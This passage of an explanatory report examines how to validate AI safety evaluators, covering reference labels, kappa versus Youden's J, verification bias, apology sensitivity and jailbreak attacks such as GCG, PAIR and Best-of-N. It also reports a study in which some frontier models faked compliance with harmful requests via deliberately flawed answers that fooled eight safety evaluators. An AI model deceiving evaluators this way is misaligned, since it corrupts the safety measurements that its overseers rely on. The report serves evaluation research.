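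The Princeton researchers want reliability thresholds to inform deployment decisions. They point to aviation, where an aircraft system must meet reliability targets before it enters service, and the targets depend on how serious a failure would be. Their proposal concerns the AI agents under test, but similar targets could apply to evaluators. For example, a filter that works alone would need a lower miss rate than a monitor backed up by two others.

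### Correcting for a judge's errors

A judge with known errors can still help to estimate a failure rate. The Network suggests a technique called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores every output, and people label a random sample. The researchers then calculate how much the human and automated rates differ in the sample, and correct the judge's overall rate by that amount:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample

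If the judge has the same error rates as the evaluator in the earlier example, it would report a rate of 2.88% when the true rate is 1%. A typical labelled sample would show the same gap, so the correction subtracts 1.88 percentage points and gives the true rate of 1%.

But the correction is uncertain because it comes from a small sample. With 10,000 outputs and 500 human labels, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the researchers used only the 500 labels, the margin would be about 0.9 points. The judge makes the estimate worse because it is wrong about 2.1% of outputs, while only 1% are harmful.

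The same judge is much more useful when harm is common. If 20% of outputs are harmful, it reduces the margin of error from about 3.5 points to 1.8. More elaborate versions of the technique give a poor judge less weight so that it doesn't make the estimate worse. But when failures are rare, the estimate's precision still depends mostly on human labels, and that is when developers would most like to avoid collecting them.

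### Laboratory criteria and current practice

In the table below, "routine" means researchers usually follow a practice. "Occasional" means some do, or at least one of the guidance documents recommends it. "Absent" means neither the Network's document nor *LLJ Cards* recommends it, although individual developers may still follow it.

| Laboratory criterion | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand defined in advance | Occasional | The Network asks for a precise definition; Chehbouni and colleagues report that researchers often struggle to give one |
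| Comparison with a reference standard | Routine | Chehbouni and colleagues describe it as the typical final step, often with human judgements as the reference |
| Both error rates reported | Occasional | Eiras and colleagues measured both for four evaluators |
| Specificity | Occasional | Chehbouni and colleagues report informal checks for bias from the order of answers |
| Detection limit | Absent | The Network and Chehbouni and colleagues do not ask how little harm a judge can detect |
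| Repeatability | Occasional | Chehbouni and colleagues ask whether researchers tested the judge's reliability; IMDA recommends repeated runs of an evaluation |
| Intermediate precision | Absent | The Network asks for records of versions and providers, but not for the judge to score the same outputs again on another day |
| Robustness | Occasional | Chehbouni and colleagues report informal tests of sensitivity to the prompt |
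| Reproducibility between laboratories | Absent | The Network and Chehbouni and colleagues ask for records that would help others repeat the work, but not for a trial between laboratories |
| Separate data for tuning and validation | Occasional | The Network recommends it and describes failure to do it as a common mistake |
| Acceptance criterion fixed in advance | Absent | The Network sets no pass mark for judges; Chehbouni and colleagues ask when refinement stopped, but not for a limit set beforehand |
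| Revalidation | Occasional | Chehbouni and colleagues ask how often a judge in continuing use needs re-evaluation, but find that researchers often reuse judges without it |

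## What should an evaluator's verdicts be compared with?

When researchers check a safety evaluator against human labels, they count every disagreement as the evaluator's mistake. This is fair only if the labels are more reliable than the evaluator. Laboratories have rules about what may be used as a reference standard, and human safety labels often don't meet them.

### Reference materials and human labels

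To check a test for lead, a laboratory can buy a reference material, such as water with a certified lead content. The European Medicines Agency's edition of the ICH guideline requires such a material to be well characterised, stable and sufficiently homogeneous, so every sample from the bottle should contain the same amount of lead, now and next month. An AI output doesn't change in storage either, but it has no certified level of harm. Its label records somebody's opinion, which another person may not share.

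Safety evaluators therefore need a reference procedure, usually having a person read the output. Under the ICH rule, this person should perform at least as well as the evaluator. Nobody knows the true error rate of these readers, but their disagreements with each other give some idea of it.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people and a judge labeled the same 1,050 responses. The two people agreed on 92.6% of them. However, the first annotator flagged 161 responses as harmful and the second flagged 103, and the published totals imply that both flagged only 93 of the same responses, little more than half of the 171 that at least one of them flagged. The judge agreed with the first annotator on 95.4% of the responses, more often than the second annotator did.

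The judge's error rates, calculated from the same totals, depend on whose labels count as correct:

| Reference standard | False negative rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 14% | 2.8% | 85% |
| Second annotator | 9% | 7.3% | 58% |

*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller sample. Three people and two judges labelled 80 items, and on every measure the judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. One person's labels are therefore too weak a reference standard for a current judge. The result doesn't prove that the judges are as accurate as people, because both may make some of the same mistakes.

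Public datasets have the same problem. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of sampled items from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. The paper estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabeled the data. This estimate extrapolates from models to people, though earlier studies had found that people disagree more than models do.

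Labelling errors distort validation results most when harm is rare. Suppose annotators made the same errors as the evaluator in the earlier example, labelling 288 of 10,000 outputs as harmful when only 100 were. A perfect evaluator would flag those 100, but the annotators would have labelled only 90 of them harmful. Its measured true positive rate would be 31% (90 of 288), and a developer who trusted the labels would reject it.

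### Defining harm before labelling it

Annotators also disagree because they are answering different questions. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the model lists steps that wouldn't work on any router. The response is harmful if the measurand is whether the model tried to comply, but safe if it is whether the output gives usable help. The labels are reversed if the model declines to help but, while explaining why, mentions a weakness that would let the user in.

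Both measurands are legitimate. The first suits a developer who wants to know whether training has taught a model to refuse, and the second suits a filter meant to keep dangerous information from users. A water laboratory makes a similar choice when it decides whether to measure total chromium or only the toxic form. If it doesn't record which one it meant to measure, nobody can tell whether its result is correct.

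The choice can change a reported rate eightfold. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected responses from 13 open models to the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions. They then scored the same responses with the judges and rubrics of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark whose scorer was used | What makes a response unsafe | Share scored unsafe |
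|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It isn't a refusal, and is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It complies in a way that violates policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, so a shared list of forbidden topics doesn't define the measurand. However, the scorers use different models as well as different rubrics, and the model that produced the 97% is small and old, so part of the spread may come from poor judging.

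A related mistake is to compare verdicts with labels made for another purpose. For example, many datasets label prompts as malicious or benign, but those labels don't show whether a response is harmful. Mishra and colleagues found that prompt labels and response labels agreed on only 50% of 41,944 pairs. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 8.5% led any of the seven tested models to respond harmfully. Some of the gap arose because "malicious" in two of the source datasets means prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions), which is different from both a harmful request and a harmful response.

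### Agreement, kappa and Youden's J

Once a team has suitable labels, it needs a measure of how well the evaluator matches them. Raw agreement is a poor choice for the same reason as accuracy. If 5% of items are harmful, an evaluator that marks every item "safe" agrees with the labels 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

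Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own proportion of "harmful" and "safe" verdicts but assigned them at random. The evaluator that always returns "safe" would match only the 95% of items labelled safe, so its chance agreement is 0.95. Its observed agreement is also 0.95, so its kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

Kappa, by contrast, falls when harm becomes rare, even if the evaluator's error rates stay the same. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends two measures that don't depend on prevalence. Youden's J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which equals (J + 1) / 2, so the two always rank evaluators in the same order. The table compares all four measures for the earlier evaluator, which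 has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%.

| Evaluator and share of harmful items | Raw agreement | Kappa | Youden's J | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "safe", 5% harmful | 95% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Earlier example, 50% harmful | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 94% |
| Earlier example, 5% harmful | 98% | 0.78 | 0.88 | 94% |
| Earlier example, 1% harmful | 98% | 0.46 | 0.88 | 94% |

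A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark of counselling conversations, a judge agreed with experts 78–87% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Some researchers use adjusted versions of kappa that are less sensitive to imbalance, and Mishra and colleagues report two of them. With two possible verdicts, these versions only rescale raw agreement, so they bring back the problem kappa was meant to solve, and the evaluator that always returns "safe" would score 0.90.

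Collot and colleagues prefer J because it shows how well a judge preserves differences between models. The earlier formula for the reported rate can be rearranged:

reported rate = false positive rate + J × prevalence

If two models produce harmful output 1% and 3% of the time, the example evaluator will report 2.88% and 4.64%. This shrinks the difference from 2 percentage points to 1.76, or 0.88 times its true size. Collot and colleagues ran 100,000 simulated comparisons in which they used different measures to choose among three judges. They chose the judge that ranked the models best in 75% of cases when they used balanced accuracy, compared with 68% when they used ordinary accuracy.

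The simulated models misbehaved between 1% and 50% of the time, so the result is weak evidence about rare failures. For these, a high J can be misleading because false alarms add noise. A judge that catches 95% of harm with a false positive rate of 10% has a J of 0.85. Another that catches 80% with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a J of about 0.80. But to compare models that fail around 1% of the time with the same certainty, the first judge would need nearly ten times as many outputs. Collot and colleagues also assume that the judge's error rates are the same for every model, and they advise readers to look at both rates as well as J. A protocol should set its limits on the two rates, though J is useful for choosing between judges when harm is fairly common.

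### Faults in the design of the comparison

Even careful annotators can produce misleading results if they see the wrong items. The items the evaluator flagged are the easiest to label, since there are few of them and somebody may have to review them anyway. In medicine, the distortion from checking mainly flagged cases is called partial verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men with a high PSA level, so they know little about how many men with a low level have cancer.

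Labelling only the posts that a moderation system flags cannot show how many harmful posts it misses. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) studied Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. They labelled 1,000 flagged posts and agreed with 83.7% of the flags. They also labelled 1,000 random posts and found that the system had caught only 22% of the harmful ones. The 22% figure is less certain because a random sample contains few harmful posts. Both figures describe a system that combines software with human moderators.

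The remedy is to label a random sample of the passed items too and scale up the result, but a small sample isn't enough when harm is rare. In the earlier example, the evaluator passed 9,712 outputs, 10 of them harmful. If annotators labelled 500 of these at random, they would find no harmful outputs about 59% of the time and conclude that the evaluator missed nothing. If they found one, they would scale it up to about 19 misses, and the estimated true positive rate would be 82% instead of the correct 90%. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) treats this as the main statistical difficulty in auditing moderation, since violations may be as rare as one in 1,000. Adding known harmful items to the test set avoids this problem, but the result then applies only to the kinds of harm the team thought to add.

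According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both the true positive rate and the true negative rate look too high. This can happen when a team sends flagged items to an expert but checks passed ones with a cheaper method, because that method will overlook many of the harms that the evaluator overlooked.

Annotators shouldn't know the evaluator's verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations, some of them after seeing a language model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but did make them more confident and shifted their labels towards the model's. When the model was evaluated against these labels, its F1 score (a combination of precision and true positive rate, with a maximum of 1) rose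 by as much as 0.56 on some labels. The experts in *MHSafeEval* worked without knowing the judge's predictions.

This rules out measuring a monitor's accuracy from staff reviews of its alerts, even though a company soon has thousands of them. The reviews cover only flagged items, so they can't show what the monitor missed. The reviewers also knew that the monitor had flagged each item, which could have influenced their decisions, so even the precision calculated from these reviews is unreliable.

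Finally, the evaluator's training data may have included the test items. A team that trains its own classifier can guard against this by setting some data aside, but a team that prompts a commercial language model can't, because it doesn't know what data the developer used. If that data included a public dataset with its labels, the judge's verdicts may partly reflect memorized labels. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists this problem, known as contamination, among the main threats to benchmarks.

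Newly written items help until models train on them. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 194 prompts about slang and events from after July 2024, close to the end of its judges' training data. That set is now public, so later models may have trained on it. A set intended for repeated validation therefore has to stay private.

### Is harm too contested for this approach?

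Everything so far assumes that each output has a correct label, even if people sometimes get it wrong. Many researchers would reject this. People disagree about what is harmful in ways that more careful reading won't resolve. Alloula and colleagues give the example of a request about alcohol, which is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and unremarkable elsewhere. A description of drug use may be essential in journalism and unacceptable in a general-purpose chatbot. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that annotators' backgrounds influence how they label hate speech, and that people familiar with gang activity label posts about it very differently from people who aren't.

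On this view, social science is a better model than chemistry. Social scientists often measure things with competing definitions, such as democracy. In the framework that Chehbouni and colleagues adopt, social scientists start with a background concept (everything people mean by the word) and choose one definition, called the systematized concept. They then choose indicators and produce scores. A chemist usually starts with the definition already settled. If most of the disagreement about harm is over what the word means, good laboratory technique won't resolve it.

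*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that a team can choose the wrong judge if it ignores cases where more than one answer is reasonable. Suppose ten people rate a joke about a nationality. Three find it toxic, three don't, and four think either answer is reasonable. If those four must choose and all pick "not toxic", only 30% of the ratings will be "toxic". A judge whose ratings split the same way might pick "toxic" whenever either answer is reasonable, and so say "toxic" 70% of the time. The judge and the people would seem to disagree badly, although they differ only in which answer they pick when both are reasonable. In an experiment with five commercial models rating toxicity, the judge that ranked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one the researchers chose by allowing for more than one reasonable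 answer.

The problem is more serious for some kinds of harm than for others. Khan and Hadfield-Menell borrowed a test from psychology, which requires two benchmarks meant to measure the same harm to rank models more similarly than one benchmark does across different harms. For fraud, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.84, slightly above the 0.81 across harms within a benchmark. Privacy failed badly, at 0.29 against 0.69, as did political campaigning and hate. Whether one model appears to protect privacy better than another may therefore depend mostly on the choice of benchmark.

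One reply is to measure whether an output breaks a written policy. A developer can decide what its product may not do without settling what harm is, and annotators can then judge outputs against that policy. This is closer to practice in chemistry than it may seem, since the ICH guideline defines accuracy as closeness to an accepted value, which may be a convention. A clear rule can also produce good agreement. In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) asked three people whether each of 1,000 responses complied with a request for research misconduct or refused it, and a version of kappa for three raters was 0.88. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), researchers picked borderline prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong, and the annotators' kappa on them was only 0.55.

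The two sets of items differ too much for the rule to explain the whole gap. Some cases also remain hard to judge even with a written rule. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten annotators judged each item after seeing the relevant rule. On responses written to fall near the rule's boundary, their individual answers matched the dataset's labels only 72.6% of the time. A language model produced those labels, so some mismatches may be the model's mistakes.

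A judge may also not follow the policy it is given. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges with and without a safety definition and found almost no difference in accuracy. They then tried altered policies, including one under which any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed about 5%. They changed over twice as many when the researchers renamed the categories "1" and "2" and left out the word "safety", so they were able to interpret the instructions. A team could therefore write its own policy and find that the judge agrees well with its annotators, even though the judge is applying the policy it learned in training. To detect this, the test set needs enough items on which the team's policy and the usual one require different verdicts.

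Another way to handle disagreement among annotators is to record it in the label. If three of ten annotators consider an output harmful, the label can be 30% instead of "safe". The team then decides what share makes an output count as harmful, which Guerdan and colleagues treat as a policy decision. A filter for weapons questions might use 20%, and a filter for rude jokes 60%. These labels take a lot of time to collect, since ten opinions on each of 500 outputs would require about 42 hours of annotation at thirty seconds per opinion.

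When no single test can settle a diagnosis, medical researchers sometimes combine several sources of evidence and have a panel of experts decide without seeing the result of the test under study. Panels cost less if they consider only the difficult items. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends fixing the procedure in advance and keeping the test's own inputs out of the reference standard. For safety evaluators, this means a judge can't break ties between annotators in its own validation. Three annotators who are each right 90% of the time will be right 97% of the time by majority vote, but only if their mistakes are independent. If none of them knows any chemistry, all three may accept the same useless recipe as usable help, so the choice of experts depends on what is being measured.

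Panelists will still disagree on some items. A team should report results for these separately, because dropping them makes the evaluator look better than it is. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the judge disagreed with one annotator on 4.6% of responses and with the other on 7.4%. Excluding the 78 responses on which the annotators disagreed with each other would have lowered the judge's disagreement rate to 2.5%.

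## Does the evaluator respond to harm or to something that accompanies it?

An evaluator can match good labels and still respond to something other than harm. If most safe answers in a test set begin with an apology, an evaluator that only detects apologies will do well on it but fail when a harmful answer begins with one. In 2008, milk tests that measured nitrogen as a proxy for protein failed in a similar way. They passed milk adulterated with melamine, which is rich in nitrogen, and infants who drank it died.

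### The nitrogen test that stood in for protein

The usual laboratory test for protein in milk measures nitrogen, which protein contains, and multiplies the result by a fixed factor. *Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder* explains that the test can't distinguish nitrogen in protein from nitrogen in anything else. Chinese producers could therefore dilute milk with water and restore its apparent protein content by adding melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics. Melamine is 67% nitrogen by mass, according to the International Risk Governance Council's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010). With the usual factor for milk, 6.38, one gram of melamine counts as about 4.3 grams of protein.

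*The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) describes how about 300,000 infants and young children developed kidney or urinary problems, and six reportedly died. One company's infant formula contained up to 2,563 mg of melamine per kilogram, according to *Chronicle of a Health Crisis* (Tillett, 2009). Authorities usually take no action on infant food below 1 mg per kilogram. Even 2,563 mg per kilogram would have raised the powder's apparent protein content by only about one percentage point.

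The nitrogen test worked well enough on ordinary milk, which contains little non-protein nitrogen, but it failed once somebody could profit from adding more. Safety evaluators face similar pressure whenever people use their verdicts to train a model or choose an attack.

### How laboratories show specificity

The European Medicines Agency's guideline describes several ways to show that a method is specific. The laboratory can test closely related chemicals, which must come out negative. It can add likely interferences to a sample and check that the result matches the untouched sample's. It can also compare the method with a second one, ideally based on a different principle. For example, *Determinations of Melamine Residue in Infant Formula Brands Available in Iran Market* used liquid chromatography, which separates the components of a mixture and so measures melamine itself.

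A laboratory can skip these experiments when the physics of the method rules out interference. This doesn't apply to a language model, because nothing about how it works prevents an apology from affecting its verdict. The guideline still allows imperfect methods if the laboratory minimises the interference and shows that the method is fit for its purpose.

| Laboratory step | Version for a safety evaluator | Expected result |
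|---|---|---|
| Test close relatives of the substance | Harmless texts on dangerous topics | No flag |
| Spike samples with likely interferences | Apologies, disclaimers or citations added to unchanged answers | Same verdict as before |
| Test known imitations | Harmful-sounding answers that wouldn't work | No flag, if the measurand is usable help |
| Compare with a method based on a different principle | Running the code in an answer, or asking a chemist to check a recipe | Same verdict |

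### Harmless texts on dangerous topics

Choosing related substances takes scientific judgement about what could interfere. For a filter on weapons questions, a team might choose safe texts such as a history of a nerve gas attack, first-aid advice for chemical burns, and a refusal that explains what is wrong with the request. A random sample of safe outputs contains few texts like these, so the team has to collect or write them.

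In chromatography, analysts can show that a method is specific by testing it on the two components that are hardest to separate. The equivalent for an evaluator is a pair of answers that differ only in harm. A team could take usable instructions for making a poison and remove the quantities and the decisive step, keeping the vocabulary and length as similar as possible. If, across many such pairs, an evaluator flagged 90% of the originals and 80% of the edited versions, it would be responding mostly to the topic.

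The edited answers are suitable negatives only if the policy allows the topic. If the policy bans any discussion of making poisons, the evaluator should flag both versions.

### Additions that leave the answer unchanged

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) ran what amounts to a spiking study on 11 judges. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts on five subjects, including misinformation and self-harm, and the researchers collected 2,303 pairs of answers from various models. They then altered answers by adding a made-up source, a closing offer of further help, or an opening apology, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", followed by the full original answer.

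In one test, each judge compared an answer with its own altered copy and had to choose the safer one or declare a tie. A more realistic test used answers from two different models. The researchers altered all of one model's answers and measured how much its win rate changed. The table gives results for five of the judges, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the judge favoured the addition, and a perfectly specific judge would score 0 throughout.

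| Judge | Apology, same answer | Apology, two models | Fake source, same answer | Fake source, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −10 | −3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −16 | −5 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | −19 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −48 | −8 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy as safer, although the rest of the text was identical. The effect was much smaller when judges compared two models, but it still exceeded 2 points for nine of the 11 judges. A model that apologises before complying could therefore look safer than one that complies without apologising. The offer of further help made little difference in this test.

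Comparing answers that are identical except for an apology probably exaggerates the problem, because the judge has nothing else on which to base a preference. The study also measured preferences between answers, so it doesn't show how often an apology would make a filter miss a harmful answer. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better or worse.

The fake source is a less convincing test. Judges tended to consider answers with it less safe, and they may have been right. A false claim that aircraft are spraying the public with chemicals is arguably more harmful if it appears to come from academic research. A team that adds text to answers to test a judge must make sure that the added text doesn't change how harmful the answers are.

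Comparing judges with human labels would not reliably have exposed their sensitivity to apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily more resistant to the additions. They point out that if 80% of the safe answers in a labelled set contain an apology, high agreement can't show whether a judge is detecting safety or apologies.

The team can run an evaluator that flags single answers on the same answers with and without the added text, such as an apology, and count the verdicts that change in each direction. Suppose 500 of the answers are harmful. If the apology makes the evaluator miss 40 that it had caught and catch 5 that it had missed, its true positive rate falls by 7 percentage points. Restyling the whole answer tests robustness and needs a separate experiment.

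### Answers that only sound harmful

A model's answer can look like dangerous instructions but be useless, just as melamine passed for protein in the nitrogen test. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some advanced models give such answers to harmful requests even when they could refuse.

The researchers told more than 80 models that they couldn't be honest, helpful and harmless at the same time, and asked them to choose which principle to sacrifice. The models could refuse, comply or pretend to comply. Many of the most advanced ones pretended to comply, but closely related models behaved differently from each other. Grok 3 rarely pretended, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often did.

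In a separate experiment, Panfilov and colleagues instructed models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. They removed any refusals and gave the remaining answers to eight evaluators, including WildGuard, ShieldGemma and the HarmBench classifier. The fakes fooled all eight, and those from more capable models were more convincing. StrongREJECT and HarmScore were fooled even when they used GPT-5 mini as the judge, although both are supposed to consider whether an answer is useful as well as whether the model complied. Llama Guard seemed to do best only because it missed many harmful answers in general.

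A filter that blocks a useless recipe does little damage. But in a benchmark, each fake recipe counts as a successful attack, so a more capable model could appear less safe than its predecessor merely because its fakes are more convincing.

The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text, to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. On three open models with 32 billion parameters each, the probe flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and less than 5% of answers to ordinary instructions.

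But ordinary answers are an easy comparison, because a fake harmful answer most resembles a real one. The researchers therefore gave maths problems harmful themes. The answers sound dangerous, but anyone can check whether they are correct, so they can serve as a reference. On these problems, the probe's F1 score was above 0.75 for large models, but it failed on small ones. This is much less impressive than 99%, but it is probably a better guide to how well the probe separates real harmful answers from fake ones.

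There is also some evidence that the probe picked up a cause of the lying. When the researchers pushed a model's activations in the direction the probe associated with dishonesty, the share of falsified maths answers rose from about 52% to 96%. Pushing them the other way reduced the share to 5%. However, the probe detects lies, not useless answers, so it would probably pass a recipe that doesn't work if the model gave it sincerely. Outside testers also can't use the probe on a commercial model unless the developer gives them access to the activations.

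### "A Coin Flip for Safety"

Researchers often test a model's safety by attacking it, and attacks can produce text unlike anything in an evaluator's original validation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined how well four evaluators handle such text: Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and used them on four open models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters and the largest with 32 billion. They used five types of attack:

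- direct prompting, which sends the plain request repeatedly
- GCG, which adds a string of characters chosen to make the model start by agreeing
- GCG-REINFORCE, which also uses an evaluator's verdicts to choose the string
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request
- Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the request, up to 10,000 times, and selects the answer that an evaluator considers most likely to be harmful.

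Another evaluator, StrongREJECT, then screened the answers, and people labelled only those it had flagged. They used a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and treated 3 or above as harmful.

To compare the four evaluators, the researchers selected 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier was right on only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct prompts and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Adjusting the threshold would hardly have helped. JailJudge scored a random harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

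Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives the number of human labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers and hired labellers did another 4,272, so the correct total is 6,642. The paper also reports that 1,437 answers (78%) were harmful and 5,205 (22%) were harmless. These percentages are swapped, since the counts work out to 21.6% harmful and 78.4% harmless. The paper also states that the number of answers fell from each level of the scale to the next, which would put at least 40% of them in the two harmless levels, not 22%. Average accuracy is given as 57% in one place and 53% in another, both close to chance.

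People labelled only what StrongREJECT flagged, so the corrected figure of 21.6% is its precision on this material. Nearly four in five of its flags were false alarms.

The claim that evaluators are little better than a coin flip is weaker, because the labelled set leaves out the many plain refusals that StrongREJECT correctly passed and that other evaluators would probably pass too. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers, 216 of them harmful, and the other 9,000 are all refusals. Another evaluator flags 70% of the 216 harmful answers, 60% of the 784 harmless answers that StrongREJECT flagged, and 1% of the refusals. It would be right 55% of the time on a balanced set drawn from the 1,000 flagged answers. Over all 10,000 answers, its true positive rate would still be 70%, but its false positive rate would be only 5.7%. This is far better than chance, although its precision would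 be only 21%.

The evaluators could also be worse than the audit suggests. Because of partial verification bias, nobody knows how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, and the other evaluators may miss the same ones.

The labelling rule asked people to judge whether the model intended to comply, so they could label an answer harmful even if its instructions would fail. An evaluator that checks for usable help would mark such an answer harmless, and the audit would count this as a mistake. But the rule can't explain StrongREJECT's false alarms. If people had required usable help, they would mostly have changed labels from harmful to harmless, and StrongREJECT's precision would have been even lower.

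The researchers also propose an easier benchmark of the 41 requests on which the evaluators did best. Average accuracy on these was 70%, but it would probably be lower on new answers because the researchers used the same results to choose the requests.

In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the evaluator's precision to remove false alarms. This correction doesn't add back harmful outputs the evaluator missed, so in the first section's example, it would reduce the reported 2.88% to 0.90%, slightly below the true 1%.

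More seriously, precision depends on the model under attack. If a model never gives a harmful answer, every flag is false and the corrected success rate should be zero. Multiplying the model's flag rate by the average precision for other models would still give a rate above zero.

### False alarms under repeated sampling

Best-of-N is especially prone to false alarms because it makes so many attempts. Standard evaluations count an attack as successful if the evaluator flags any of the answers to a request. If all the answers are harmless and the evaluator's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

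1 − (1 − false positive rate)^(number of answers)

An evaluator with a false positive rate of 2% will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 87% of the time. If a safe model were sampled 100 times per request and one flagged answer counted as a failure, it would therefore appear to fail on about 87 of every 100 requests.

| False positive rate | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 10,000 answers |
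|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

To keep the chance of at least one false flag below 5% over 10,000 harmless answers, the evaluator could wrongly flag no more than about one in 195,000. The table also shows why attacks with different numbers of attempts aren't comparable. An attack that makes 100 attempts per request will seem much more effective than one that makes 10, even if neither ever works.

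Errors on answers to the same request are likely to be correlated. An evaluator with an average false positive rate of 2% might flag every answer to two requests in 100 and none of the answers to the others, in which case extra attempts would make no difference. With 100 attempts per request, the chance of at least one false positive lies between 2%, as in this example, and 87%, which assumes independent errors.

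Even 87% can be too low if the attack uses the evaluator's verdicts, as GCG-REINFORCE does, because the attack may steer the model towards text that the evaluator wrongly flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* classes PAIR as free of this risk, but also describes PAIR as using feedback from a safety judge.

The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag had an independent 21.6% chance of being correct, 13 flags would give 95% confidence that at least one answer was harmful. But a perfectly safe model could also receive 13 flags, all of them false. Having a person read the flagged answers until they find a harmful one would be better.

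A team can also measure false alarms directly, much as chemists run blank samples that contain none of the substance they are looking for. The team would collect 100 harmless answers to each of many requests, run the evaluator on all of them, and count how many requests have at least one flagged answer.

### Why agreement between evaluators is not proof

Another way to reduce false alarms is to count a flag only if two evaluators agree. If each has a false positive rate of 2% and their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless answer only 0.04% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this happens about 1% of the time. Over 100 attempts, the chance that both evaluators flag the same harmless answer at least once is 4% with independent errors and 64% with correlated ones.

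Judges' errors are often correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The reference standard was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli used a standard formula to estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

effective number = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

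On one set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The nine were unanimous on 319 items, and their shared answer was correct on 290 (90.9%) and wrong on 29. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been correct on 99.99% of the items on which they were unanimous.

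Kohli's tasks aren't about safety, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better response in each pair. Although these judges come from different companies, their errors had a correlation of 0.60, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models raised the equivalent number of independent judges to 3.1, but the majority vote was still right only 71% of the time.

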